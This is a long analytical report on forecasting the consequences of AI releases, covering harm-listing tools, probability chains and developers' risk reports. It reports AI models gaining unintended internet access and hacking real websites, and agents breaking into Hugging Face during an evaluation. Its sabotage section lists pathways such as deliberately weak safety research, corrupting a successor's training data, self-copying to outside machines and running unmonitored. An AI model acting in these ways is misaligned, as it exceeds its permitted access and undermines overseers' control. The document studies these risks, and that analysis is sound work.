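Farsight is a tool that appears beside the window where someone writes instructions for an AI application. It shows news reports of related incidents and uses a language model to suggest uses, affected people and harms, which the user can edit. To test it, Wang and colleagues had 42 participants list harms unaided, then with one of three aids, then unaided again for a similar product. Fourteen people used Farsight, 14 used a reduced version and 14 used a written guide based on existing materials. In the final round, the Farsight group listed an average of 2.42 more harms than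 at the start, and the reduced-version group listed 3.00 more. The guide group's average barely changed, falling by 0.14.

The extra harms were rated neither more likely nor more severe on average, but the ratings could have hidden a real difference because the seven raters, four of whom wrote the paper, agreed only slightly more than chance would produce. The test also took place in a single session, so it does not show whether the habit lasts. More promisingly, Farsight users became more likely to consider people who never use the product and harms that lead to other harms. Some participants rejected such entries, arguing that a tool cannot harm people who don't use it. A team with that view would delete the maintainers from its list, so a team needs to decide whether to count non-users before it starts.

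Barnett and colleagues used GPT-4 to write whole scenarios, starting from the ten themes in the news study. When the prompt contained only a theme, the model repeated a few impacts. Of ten scenarios about well-being, nine involved mental harm and none involved physical harm. The researchers therefore prompted it with each of the 50 specific impacts by name and had it write every scenario twice, once without and once with the transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act in force. After they discarded unsuitable scenarios, 117 pairs remained, and 234 people rated them. The raters judged that the rules would reduce harms to labour and well-being but do little for social cohesion or security.

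These are opinions about stories, and a model that has just read a law may write a story in which the law works. Anyone making a list can learn more from the early failure, in which GPT-4 could describe a harm that people had already identified but covered only a few of those harms on its own.

In newer work testing whether a model helps a team of people, Govers and colleagues ran ten workshops with 54 participants, half of them with an AI assistant based on GPT-4.1. For a chatbot companion, teams with the assistant listed 96 risks and teams without it listed 80, and independent raters found the assisted teams' risks somewhat more plausible and more severe. For software that allocates donor kidneys, the counts were 46 and 42, with no significant difference in plausibility or severity. Each combination of product, method and assistance had only one team, so one talkative group could account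 for part of the gap.

The researchers also noticed that the risks people thought of were more systemic and longer-term, while those the assistant suggested mostly concerned what the model could do. They did not measure this difference, but if it holds up, models are weakest at identifying the second- and third-order effects that developers most need help with. Participants preferred to think first and consult the assistant when they got stuck, and one admitted that under time pressure the team became less critical of its suggestions. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4.1, let alone GPT-3, and may give better-informed answers about kidney allocation, but they could still tend to repeat the obvious.

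Supplying records of real events can also reduce that habit. *RiskLens* (2026) describes BLIP, a tool that extracts undesirable consequences of digital technologies from online articles and sorts them for researchers. Such a tool can only return harms someone has already written about, but these include many a given team has never heard of.

### Cascading effects

All these methods need an accurate picture of the product people will use, which is often more than the model. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that most evaluations test either a model by itself or a finished application from the outside. Both can miss how the application's parts interact. Their example is a workplace mental health chatbot. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed", a database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines, an outside service classifies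 the case as a crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report about a moment of stress. Testing the language model alone would not have revealed this, and testing the whole chatbot might reveal the bad result but not its cause. Different companies control the parts, so perhaps none of them can see the full sequence.

The repair agent could produce its flood of reports in the same way. Suppose the agent marks uncertain findings as "possible", a customer's script drops that label, and a reporting tool files every finding it receives. Each part works as intended, but the maintainers get guesses that look like confirmed flaws. A developer that tests only the agent would measure an acceptable rate of false alarms.

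The argument is conceptual and includes no experiment showing how often such interactions cause harm or whether an audit would catch them. A serious practical objection is that customers can combine a model with other software in more ways than anyone can test, and agents increasingly choose their own tools as they work. Neumann and Singh acknowledge this difficulty and treat it as a subject for research. For now, a developer could at least test a few of the most common set-ups. "Cascade" here means interactions along the supply chain. A futures wheel is better suited to finding the later reactions of maintainers, criminals and governments.

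### How to find what a list has missed

A team that has filled a board with notes tends to feel that it has covered everything. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) tested whether that feeling is justified in a British hospital setting. Two teams, each drawn from several professions, carried out separate failure mode and effects analyses (FMEAs) on the use of the same two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers then compared the results with direct observation of the work, the views of other healthcare professionals and the hospital trust's incident reports.

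The teams described the steps of the process correctly, but they missed failures that other professionals named, and they did not list omitted doses, the most common failure in the incident reports. The teams were analysing their own routine work, and records of past errors were available in the same organisation. A developer trying to foresee how strangers will react to a new product should expect to miss more.

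Comparing two teams' lists also gives an estimate of how many effects both teams missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. They trap, mark and release some animals, then trap again and count how many of the second catch are marked. Suppose one team lists 40 effects of the repair agent and another lists 30, with 12 on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all effects, there are about 100 in total. The combined list has 58, so about 42 are missing.

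The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every effect is equally easy to find. But both teams find the obvious effects, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too small. Colleagues also share blind spots, as the omitted doses show, and no calculation based on overlap can reveal an effect that both teams were bound to miss. Someone must also decide when two differently worded entries describe the same effect. The result is best read as a rough minimum. A small overlap is clear evidence that the list is incomplete, but a large overlap is much weaker evidence that it is complete.

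A second team adds a lot of work. *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety* (Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake, 2021) used two independent teams of pharmacists, who spent two months on the dispensing process of one Sri Lankan hospital. Few AI developers would spend that long listing the consequences of a release, but a second group could complete a futures wheel in an afternoon.

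### When the list is long enough

Running out of ideas is a poor reason to stop listing consequences. In Govers and colleagues' workshops, the teams working on kidney allocation had particular trouble coming up with more. Kidney allocation is unlikely to have fewer consequences than a chatbot, so the teams probably knew less about it. Reaching a target number of entries is no better a reason to stop, because a team can do that by splitting one harm into five.

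A developer can stop looking for consequences when further searching is unlikely to change the release decision. To judge this, it can make a first list and then consult new sources one at a time, such as a second team, affected people, incident records and a language model. After each source, it counts only the new entries that would lead it to add a safeguard, set a trigger or change who gets access. It is reasonable to stop when two sources in a row add no such entries. The choice of two is a matter of judgement, and a developer should require more before publishing weights. Consulting the language model first may steer everyone else's suggestions.

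For the repair agent, the maintainers' answers would easily pass this test, because they would give the developer a reason to merge duplicate reports and to track how long repairs take. A later suggestion that maintainers might also become irritable would fail it, because it would call for no safeguards beyond those two.

When threat modelling has already identified a hazard of particular concern, Mylius suggests that analysts concentrate on preventing it instead of trying to cover everything. This means following one branch of the wheel much further, with more causes and conditions, and leaving the rest rough.

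The finished list has to be short enough for a decision-maker to read. The team can usually merge entries that call for the same safeguard, and it should rewrite vague ones. Govers and colleagues told their teams that "mental health" was too broad for a developer to act on, while a chatbot that flatters its users into dependence was specific enough. The developer should keep the discarded entries on file, with the reason for dropping each one. If an effect missing from the final list later occurs, the developer can then tell whether its team never thought of it or considered and dismissed it, because the two mistakes need different remedies.

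## How to turn a list into scenarios with probabilities

To decide which consequences on the finished list justify delaying a launch or paying for a safeguard, the developer needs to know how likely each one is and how much a different kind of release would change it. Most entries are too vague to estimate. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly argues that people discuss AI catastrophes in broad terms and rarely set out, step by step, how today's systems could cause one. The developer therefore has to rewrite each vague entry as a scenario, with steps specific enough that an outsider could later check whether each one happened.

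One branch of the futures wheel for the invented software-repair agent already runs from a flood of flaw reports to criminals exploiting a flaw. As a scenario, it might have these three steps, all within a year of the launch to paying customers:

1. At most of the 100 open-source projects that customers rely on most, flaw reports arrive faster than the maintainers can check them.
2. The typical wait for a repair at those projects rises above 90 days.
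3. Criminals use a flaw that was waiting in one of those queues to break into at least 1,000 organisations.

### Multiplying along the chain

The developer assigns each step a conditional probability, which is the probability that it happens if all the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole scenario. Suppose the developer puts step 1 at 0.6, step 2 at 0.4 once step 1 has happened, and step 3 at 0.25 once both have. The scenario then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.06, or about 1 in 17.

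Analysts can easily forget the condition and use the overall chance of a slowdown instead. Suppose repairs had only a 0.05 chance of slowing down that much without the flood of reports. Their overall chance of slowing down would be 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.26. Using 0.26 in place of 0.4 would give a final answer of 0.039, about a third too low, because it treats the flood and the slowdown as unrelated.

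The 0.06 also covers only one route to the break-ins. Criminals might take another, for example by using the agent to find flaws that nobody has reported, and that route needs its own chain. Adding the two results slightly overstates the total probability, since both routes could lead to break-ins in the same year.

### A separate estimate for each release option

Whether a 6% risk justifies cancelling the launch depends on what the alternatives would achieve. Suppose the developer could give maintainers the agent 90 days before paying customers get it. Maintainers could then set up filters for duplicate reports and repair many flaws before anyone reports them. The table compares the two options, again with illustrative numbers.

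| Step | General release at once | Maintainers get access 90 days earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Reports exceed what maintainers can check | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Repairs take more than 90 days | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Criminals exploit a waiting flaw | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Whole scenario | 0.06 | 0.015 |

Early access cuts the overall probability by three quarters, though no single step's probability falls by more than half. If the break-ins would cost $200 million, the expected loss falls from $12 million to $3 million. The developer can weigh that $9 million reduction against the cost of making customers wait 90 days, including losses from flaws in their own code that stay open in the meantime.

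The scenario also needs a probability for the case where the agent isn't released, because competitors may sell similar agents that swamp the maintainers with reports anyway. If that probability is 0.02, general release adds only 0.04. Early access, at 0.015, would then be slightly safer than no release, since maintainers would have help with the reports they would get anyway. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had forecasters make a broadly similar comparison between ways of deploying it.

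Published estimates of AI risk rarely allow such comparisons. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which 272 researchers assessed 24 risks. They gave a 12% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, meaning more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. They put the chance above 20% if no efforts were made to reduce the risk. The researchers evidently think those efforts help a good deal, but both figures cover the whole industry and every kind of precaution, so a developer can't use them to estimate how much one safeguard on one model reduces the risk.

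### What ranges do to the answer

Nobody knows that the chance of a repair backlog is 0.4 rather than 0.3 or 0.5, so it is more honest to give a range. Suppose the developer puts the probabilities of the three steps of a general release at 0.4 to 0.8, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.4. Multiplying the lowest values gives 0.008, or 1 in 125, and multiplying the highest gives 0.192, or almost 1 in 5. The highest result is 24 times the lowest because the tops of the three ranges are two, three and four times the bottoms, and these factors multiply too.

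Both extremes require the team to be wrong in the same direction at every step. If each probability is equally likely to lie anywhere in its range and the errors are unrelated, about nine in ten results fall between 0.02 and 0.12. But a team that is too relaxed about one step is probably too relaxed about the others, so the extremes are more likely than they would be with unrelated errors.

A wide range can still be enough to make a decision. If early access cuts the risk by three quarters across the whole range, it saves between $1.2 million and $28.8 million. That clearly justifies a wait that costs $500,000, but this scenario alone clearly doesn't justify one that costs $40 million. The developer needs a better estimate only if the cost of waiting falls within the range of savings. The last step in the estimate has the widest range, but a few phone calls to maintainers would narrow the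 first step with far less effort.

### Anthropic's chain for novel biological weapons

Developers have begun to publish estimates like this for real models. In February 2026, Anthropic described three steps that would lead to a catastrophe from a new kind of biological or chemical weapon: a well-resourced group tries to design the weapon, the group succeeds, and somebody deploys it, deliberately or by accident. The company judged each step plausible but the whole sequence "highly unlikely", and gave no probabilities.

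The next version, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, kept the chain and added probabilities. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a summary by the newsletter writer thezvi, the company put the chance of an attempt at 1% to 10% for each threat actor, the chance of an attempt succeeding at 1% to 10%, and the chance of someone then using the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000, and multiplying the high ends gives 0.002, or 1 in 500, which is 400 times higher.

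These results are for one actor. The totals in thezvi's account are ten times as high at both ends, running from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit an assumption of about ten actors. Assuming 20 actors instead would double the upper figure to roughly 1 in 25.

Several of thezvi's objections concern the inputs. One is that an actor might make more than one attempt, which would raise its chance of success. The 1% to 10% chance that a large state tries also looks low to thezvi given the historical record, at least if the state believed it could succeed. The range for use looks far too low to thezvi, particularly for accidental release, which has happened before. Anthropic itself cited credible evidence in February that secret weapons programmes exist. This doesn't make the first step certain, because a secret programme isn't necessarily trying to build something worse than any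 natural pandemic.

The most serious objection is that AI assistance affects more than one step. It makes success more likely, and a group that expects to succeed is more likely to try. If a model tripled both the probability of an attempt and the probability that it succeeds, the total would rise ninefold. A release decision depends on that increase, which a single total for the decade doesn't show.

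Publishing the numbers was still an improvement. Readers of the February version could hardly dispute "highly unlikely", because the phrase would fit both 1 in 50 and 1 in 20,000. Critics of the August version can say which step they think is wrong and by how much. They can also disagree about what the answer means. For example, thezvi thinks even 2% per decade, the top of the range, makes preventing such an attack extremely important.

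### How detail distorts a probability

Writing a scenario tends to make people's probability estimates worse, and arithmetic can't correct bad estimates. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then break off relations. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it is one way the first could happen. Yet the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for a break in relations and 0.47% for an invasion followed by a break. This error, called the conjunction fallacy, occurred because the invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

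A related error, the unpacking effect, arises when someone splits an outcome into alternatives. Tversky and Derek Koehler, in *Support Theory* (1994), asked students about the cause of a randomly chosen death in the United States. One group put the probability of a natural cause at 58% on average. Another group estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and its average estimates of 22%, 18% and 33% add up to 73%. Describing the parts brought to mind possibilities that students had missed when given only the general label.

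Unpacking sometimes makes estimates more accurate. Natural causes account for more than 90% of deaths, so splitting them into a longer list brought the students' estimates closer to the truth. But splitting unnatural causes into accidents, homicides and the rest raised estimates that were already much too high. A team that unpacks only the harms of a release and leaves "nothing much happens" as a single entry will probably overestimate the harms.

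For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock had experts work through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. Afterwards, they gave competing outcomes probabilities that added up to well over 100%, although only one could occur. Experts who drew on many ideas inflated their probabilities more than those who explained everything with one big theory, apparently because they could find a convincing story for more of the futures. These experts otherwise made better forecasts, so a company can't solve the problem by hiring open-minded people.

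Readers can make a similar mistake with the survey that Axios describes. Its respondents gave 12% each to catastrophes from dangerous AI capabilities and catastrophes from AI-enabled weapons and mass harm. Help with building biological weapons belongs to the first category and seems to fit the second too, so adding the two figures to get 24% may count some catastrophes twice.

Splitting a scenario into successive steps has the opposite effect and tends to lower the estimate. Suppose someone adds two steps to the repair agent's chain, "criminals write a working attack" and "the attack spreads before anyone notices", and gives each a probability of 0.7. The total falls from 0.06 to 0.03. It should have stayed the same, because the original 0.25 for the last step already included both conditions. The analyst should have raised that 0.25 to compensate, but people often don't. An analyst who wants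 a small number can therefore get one by adding steps, which is a good reason for thezvi's suspicion of any argument that a disaster needs several unlikely events in a row.

A developer can limit both distortions by having one group estimate the probability of the final outcome before seeing any scenario, while another group estimates the probability of each step. The first group should ideally start from how often something similar has happened before. If the step probabilities multiply to 0.06 and the direct estimate is 0.2, either the scenario omits other routes to the same harm or at least one estimate is wrong, and the two groups have to find out which. The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes should also add up to 100%, including a share for outcomes that nobody has thought of.

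### Forecasts that depend on the pace of progress

Conditional forecasts can also show what people disagree about. Karger, Kuusela, Tetlock and colleagues (2026) used them in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* to separate beliefs about AI's abilities from beliefs about its effects on the US economy. They surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the economy under each.

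In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The researchers told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation or practical difficulties might delay its use.

On average, economists gave a 61.4% probability to moderate or rapid AI progress. Even so, the median respondent in every group expected the economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with a typical medium-run forecast of 2.0% from government agencies and private forecasters. If progress was rapid, economists expected growth of 3.5% and a fall in labour force participation from 62% to 55% by 2050. The researchers attribute about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. Estimates varied much more in the rapid scenario than in the overall forecasts.

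Karger and colleagues then found that most of the experts' disagreement came from different views about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views about how soon it would arrive. More capability tests would therefore settle little of it.

A developer can't use these economic forecasts directly for a release decision, because the forecasts depend on progress across the whole industry. One company's launch might bring rapid progress forward by a few weeks or make no difference. The forecasts are also opinions about conditions with no close precedent, so the forecasters' good records on other questions are limited evidence that they are right about this one.

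### Models that convert test results into risk

Some researchers replace a single scenario with a model of all attacks of a certain kind. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, built nine such models for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Each model splits a type of cyberattack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. Multiplying these four quantities gives the expected damage. If AI raised each of them by 20%, the expected damage would roughly double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

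To connect the models to tests, SaferAI asked cybersecurity experts what a given score on a hacking benchmark would mean for each quantity. It also had language models play the part of experts. A computer then repeatedly drew a value from each of the resulting ranges and multiplied the values together, producing a spread of possible totals. The same method narrows the repair agent's range to 0.02–0.12 when the errors are unrelated.

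The weak point is converting a score into real attacks, because the damage also depends on who uses the AI model and against whom. Records of actual misuse can help. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) sorted a year of AI-assisted attacks by technique, using the same public catalogue as SaferAI. The patterns they found cast doubt on the usual practice of judging how dangerous an attacker is by technical sophistication or the number of techniques used. A risk model based on either measure could therefore miss dangerous attackers.

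*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by GovAI, works through a full example for biological attacks. It assumes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That increase would mean 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion in damage. These figures imply an average of roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

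That estimate compares the risk before and after AI assistance, as a release decision requires, and the analysis also finds that safeguards could reduce the risk significantly. But the 10 points are an assumption, so a developer would have to show that its model raises people's abilities by about that much. A good score on a biology exam would not be enough. The result also can't be used to check Anthropic's range, which concerns well-resourced groups and weapons that don't exist yet.

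### When words serve better

A developer can sometimes choose without estimating probabilities, for example if early access lowers the risk at every step and has almost no drawbacks. Words are also better than numbers when nobody has a basis for an estimate, such as of how a particular government would respond to a capability it has never faced. A figure such as 15% would suggest knowledge that nobody has, and other people would soon use it in their own calculations. It would be more useful to describe what might provoke the government to act and what warning signs the developer would see.

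In February, Anthropic had reasonable grounds for using words rather than numbers, because it did not yet know which kinds of AI help would matter most to someone developing a novel weapon and thought the threat was hard to connect to capability tests. Six months later, it gave numerical ranges, but they were so wide that they mostly reflected the same uncertainty.

Words need fixed meanings, though. As thezvi points out, Anthropic's "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, and the August report retroactively changed one of February's ratings from "very low" to "low". Readers can't tell whether the company raised its estimate twofold or fiftyfold. A developer could avoid this by defining its terms at the front of the document. For example, "unlikely" could mean a 5% to 20% chance over a year, and "very unlikely" less than 5%. The repair agent's scenario would then be unlikely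 with a general release and very unlikely with early access for maintainers, and an executive who reads only the summary would still see that the two options differ.

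## What developers' published documents contain

Developers' documents differ most in how far they trace a model's consequences. Some describe only what the model can do, while others also describe how people and institutions might respond. A document can mention a consequence without letting it influence the conclusion, so it helps to check both where an effect comes up and how much weight the developer gives it.

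In its March 2023 system card for GPT-4, OpenAI expected the model to affect even jobs that require years of education, such as legal work, and warned that some workers could be displaced. It also said that if several banks used GPT-4 to think about threats to the economy, their decisions could become more alike, which would create a new risk to the financial system. This is a third-order effect, because the release leads banks to adopt the model and their shared reliance on it then makes the system more fragile. OpenAI also worried that the launch would push rivals to move faster, and it had forecasters study the problem. It promised further monitoring of the effects on jobs, but it gave no probability for the job losses or the banking problem and named no condition under which either would change its plans.

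### The threat models in Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's first full Risk Report, from February 2026, covered far fewer subjects in much more depth. In it, Anthropic assessed its safeguards as well as its models. Most of the analysis concerned Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. The company examined four threats:

- Sabotage, in which a model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible".
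- Automated research and development, in which AI speeds up technical progress so much that it upsets the balance of power or people lose control of AI. The rating was "very low".
- Known chemical or biological weapons in the hands of individuals or small groups, again "very low but not negligible".
- New chemical or biological weapons from better-resourced groups, which Anthropic rated "low" with substantial uncertainty.

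Automated research has the longest chain of consequences. Anthropic describes how an authoritarian government could turn a growing lead in AI into a lead in science and technology, and then into new power to wage war or watch its citizens. The company thinks the stakes could be several times higher here than for any of the other threats, but its staff could not agree on a probability.

The "very low" rating, however, depends almost entirely on the first step. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 was still far from automating all of the company's research, though this was getting harder to demonstrate with tests. On one internal test, Anthropic could rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher only if it scored below 0.6, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. None of the 16 technical employees Anthropic surveyed thought the model was likely to become a replacement for an entry-level researcher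 within three months, even with better tools. But they estimated that it raised productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

Stopping at the first step saves work, because a chain can't be likely if its first step is very unlikely. But Anthropic was assessing full automation, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objects that this overlooks how much AI can speed up research before full automation. The employees' productivity estimates support the objection, although they are only impressions. By August, Anthropic believed that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

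### Eight pathways to sabotage

Anthropic described eight pathways for sabotage, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, groups in pairs. A model could deliberately do poor safety research or tamper with a few important experiments. It could help a later model misbehave by leaving weaknesses in the company's code or by corrupting the later model's training data. It could escape control by copying itself to an outside computer or by running unmonitored on Anthropic's own machines. It could also undermine research at another AI company or distort the information that reaches government leaders.

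Each of these pathways makes a later catastrophe more likely but is not itself one, and Anthropic judges a pathway's importance by the size of that increase. For example, if sabotage raises the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 3%, it increases the expected harm by half. For each pathway, the company considers how often the model would have to misbehave, how difficult its actions would be, and what would stop it.

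Anthropic considers people's reactions in this analysis, mostly as a source of protection. It expects that if its staff detected even a handful of clear sabotage attempts, they could remove the model from important work or watch it more closely. It also argues that catching a model in an escape attempt might reduce risk more than a successful escape would increase it. When assessing governments, it relies partly on their caution about new technology and on AI's poor reputation for reliability.

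That last argument is a second-order judgement. Anthropic says it would doubt its analysis if it learned that a major government using Claude had come to rely on any language model heavily enough for the model to influence high-stakes decisions. This condition is close to a trigger, but the only consequence Anthropic states is that the old analysis might no longer apply.

The August report is 186 pages long and sets out the argument more formally. It divides misalignment (roughly, a model's pursuit of something that a well-informed person would find unethical or clearly objectionable) into several kinds, and splits the risk from each into three factors:

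Risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm that nobody prevents

The last factor includes the company's own reaction. Anthropic argues that a misbehaving model would probably make more than one attempt, many of them where the company is watching, and that someone would notice at least one and the company would then fix the problem. The newsletter writer thezvi doubts that anyone would notice. In one evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company discovered this only after events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past records.

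Anthropic also narrowed its description of the sabotage threat in August. In February, it had listed innocent mistakes in high-stakes settings among the possible causes of sabotage, but the August version excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code, according to thezvi. That leaves out a lot of unintended harm. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation, and thezvi thinks most of the harm in the events around that break-in was incidental to the agents' goals.

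Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that, despite the narrower definition, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The threat models in Anthropic's report cover only misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, not cyberattacks. thezvi understands the argument that a cyberattack alone isn't catastrophic enough to include, but thinks the company needs to deal with the risk anyway.

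The ratings are also hard to follow from one report to the next. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the rating for automated research as staying at "low", although the February rating was "very low". A table of old and new ratings, with a reason for each change, would prevent this confusion.

### Marginal and industry-wide risk

For each threat, Anthropic assesses both marginal risk, which is what its models add to the risk from other developers' systems, and absolute risk, which is what the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Marginal risk can be small even when absolute risk is large. If ten companies sold equally dangerous models with equally weak safeguards, withdrawing one model would barely reduce the danger, so each company could truthfully call its marginal risk small.

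In February, Anthropic gave the same rating on both measures for sabotage, automated research and new weapons. This makes sense when the main argument is that the models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, because ten incapable models are not much more dangerous than one. The two measures should differ more as models improve and the argument depends more on safeguards.

Neither measure gives the actual risk from the industry, because some developers have weaker safeguards than Anthropic. Both also leave out Anthropic's influence on what other developers build. If an Anthropic release leads a competitor to train a dangerous model sooner, that model adds to the competitor's risk but not to Anthropic's measured marginal risk.

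### Acceleration and the cost-benefit test

Anthropic discusses this influence in a separate section of the February report. It describes three ways in which it may help other developers to build powerful models sooner:

1. They can train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation, which Anthropic prohibits and tries to prevent.
2. They can learn from leaked secrets, or work out how Anthropic improved a model by studying it.
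3. Anthropic's commercial success attracts investment to the whole industry, and its demand for computing power encourages suppliers to produce more.

The developers that benefit may not have comparable safeguards. Anthropic therefore accepts that it could increase the risk of a catastrophe even if its own models remain safe.

It also argues that acceleration could reduce risk. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but it might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. It might also bring very advanced AI while computing hardware is still fairly scarce, which would limit how suddenly AI could improve further. Anthropic doesn't know which effects are larger, and calls acceleration a meaningful caveat to its findings of low risk.

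Anthropic concludes that its development and deployment of AI so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test", although it says it can't assess the effect of acceleration. It doesn't estimate how much acceleration might help or harm. The conclusion could still hold if help and harm were equally likely and similar in size, because the expected effect would then be about zero, but Anthropic doesn't argue that they are. If the effect could be much larger than the direct risks, the result of the test depends mostly on acceleration.

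A reader could easily miss this problem. The main text mentions acceleration just before the cost-benefit finding, but the executive summary gives the finding without that caveat. The discussion of acceleration takes up about a page, compared with about four for Anthropic's benefits to society.

Those benefits include reactions by other organisations. Anthropic hopes that other developers will copy its safety techniques and that policymakers will see them as practical enough to require by law. Its examples include its privacy-preserving system for studying how people use AI, which has inspired similar work elsewhere. These are also second-order effects, and are hard to measure for much the same reasons as acceleration. But Anthropic uses the helpful reactions to support its conclusion and treats the harmful ones as a caveat.

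The table shows how the February report treats different reactions.

| Reaction to Anthropic's models | Where it comes up | Effect on the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice sabotage and restrict the model | Sabotage | Lowers the risk rating |
| Governments rely heavily on language models | Sabotage | Would call the rating into doubt |
| Wider filters on biology questions slow useful research | New weapons | Gives a reason to hesitate before widening the filters |
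| Other developers build powerful models sooner | Acceleration | Caveat, with no rating |
| Other developers copy Anthropic's safety techniques | Benefits | Supports the cost-benefit finding |
| Employers replace workers | Outside the four threats | None |

According to Benzinga, Anthropic found in August that its work still passed the test, even though the company had become more worried about misalignment and saw early signs that AI was speeding up its research. The February report had said the benefits would matter more to the argument as risks rose. To judge whether the test could ever fail, a reader would need to know how much risk the company thinks those benefits can justify.

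### Job losses

Anthropic already collects some of the evidence it would need to analyse job losses. In August, it tested how well its models could substitute for its researchers. thezvi reports scores of 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2, a stronger internal model. In the comments on *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader argues that a model able to replace Anthropic's staff could also replace workers in many other jobs. Anthropic uses the test to judge whether AI might upset the balance of power or escape human control, but does not extend the analysis to unemployment.

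In *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's economists modelled how AI might affect jobs, growth and unemployment in the United States. Readers can enter their own predictions about AI capabilities and see the economy that would result. It covers economic consequences in much more depth than the GPT-4 system card did, but it concerns AI progress in general rather than any single release.

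A practical reason for this separation is that the effect of one launch would be very hard to isolate, because employers can choose among several companies' models and may take years to reorganise their work around any of them. A developer could still say which jobs its new model can do that its previous one couldn't, and which of its customers are likely to use it for them, since it has better information about both than any outside economist.

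### Reporting on social impacts

Most developers publish nothing as long as Anthropic's Risk Reports, and a broader sample suggests that their reporting on social impacts is patchy. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) covers 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, along with 248 later sources. Of those later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 came entirely from developers, and in 20 a developer reported on both its own and other companies' models. The researchers also interviewed developers.

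The reports were scored by a common scheme on seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it was declining in areas such as bias and environmental impact. Third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously than developers did.

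Some of that contrast may come from how the researchers found their sources. They collected developers' reports by looking for model releases, but found third-party papers mainly by searching for each social impact by name, and a paper that turns up in a search for bias will discuss bias. They also kept only peer-reviewed papers from that search, which should favour careful work. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what outsiders can examine than of how often they do.

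Developers told the researchers in interviews that they gave these disclosures low priority unless disclosing helped sell the model or satisfied a legal requirement, which helps explain the gaps. Outsiders can't always fill these gaps, because only the developer has authoritative information about where its training data came from, what the model cost to build, and how it treated content moderators.

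Even complete answers on all seven subjects would cover only the beginning of the chain of effects. Reuel and colleagues left out effects on society, such as changes in trust, inequality or the concentration of authority, because those depend on how people use a model. That is reasonable for a study of general-purpose models, but it means a developer could score well without considering any second-order effects. For instance, a developer might measure a model's racial bias accurately and never mention what happens when most large employers screen applicants with that model.

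### Short lists and orphan risks

Anthropic says it keeps its list of risks short because it can develop better analyses and safeguards by concentrating on a few than by "spreading ourselves thin". It adds that some of this work will also help with other risks. It chooses threats that have high expected damage and to which AI contributes something that other technologies don't. It gives lower priority to attacks that have historically been rare or less damaging, unless it has a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern. It also considers whether work on one threat would help with another, and whether there would be enough warning to respond.

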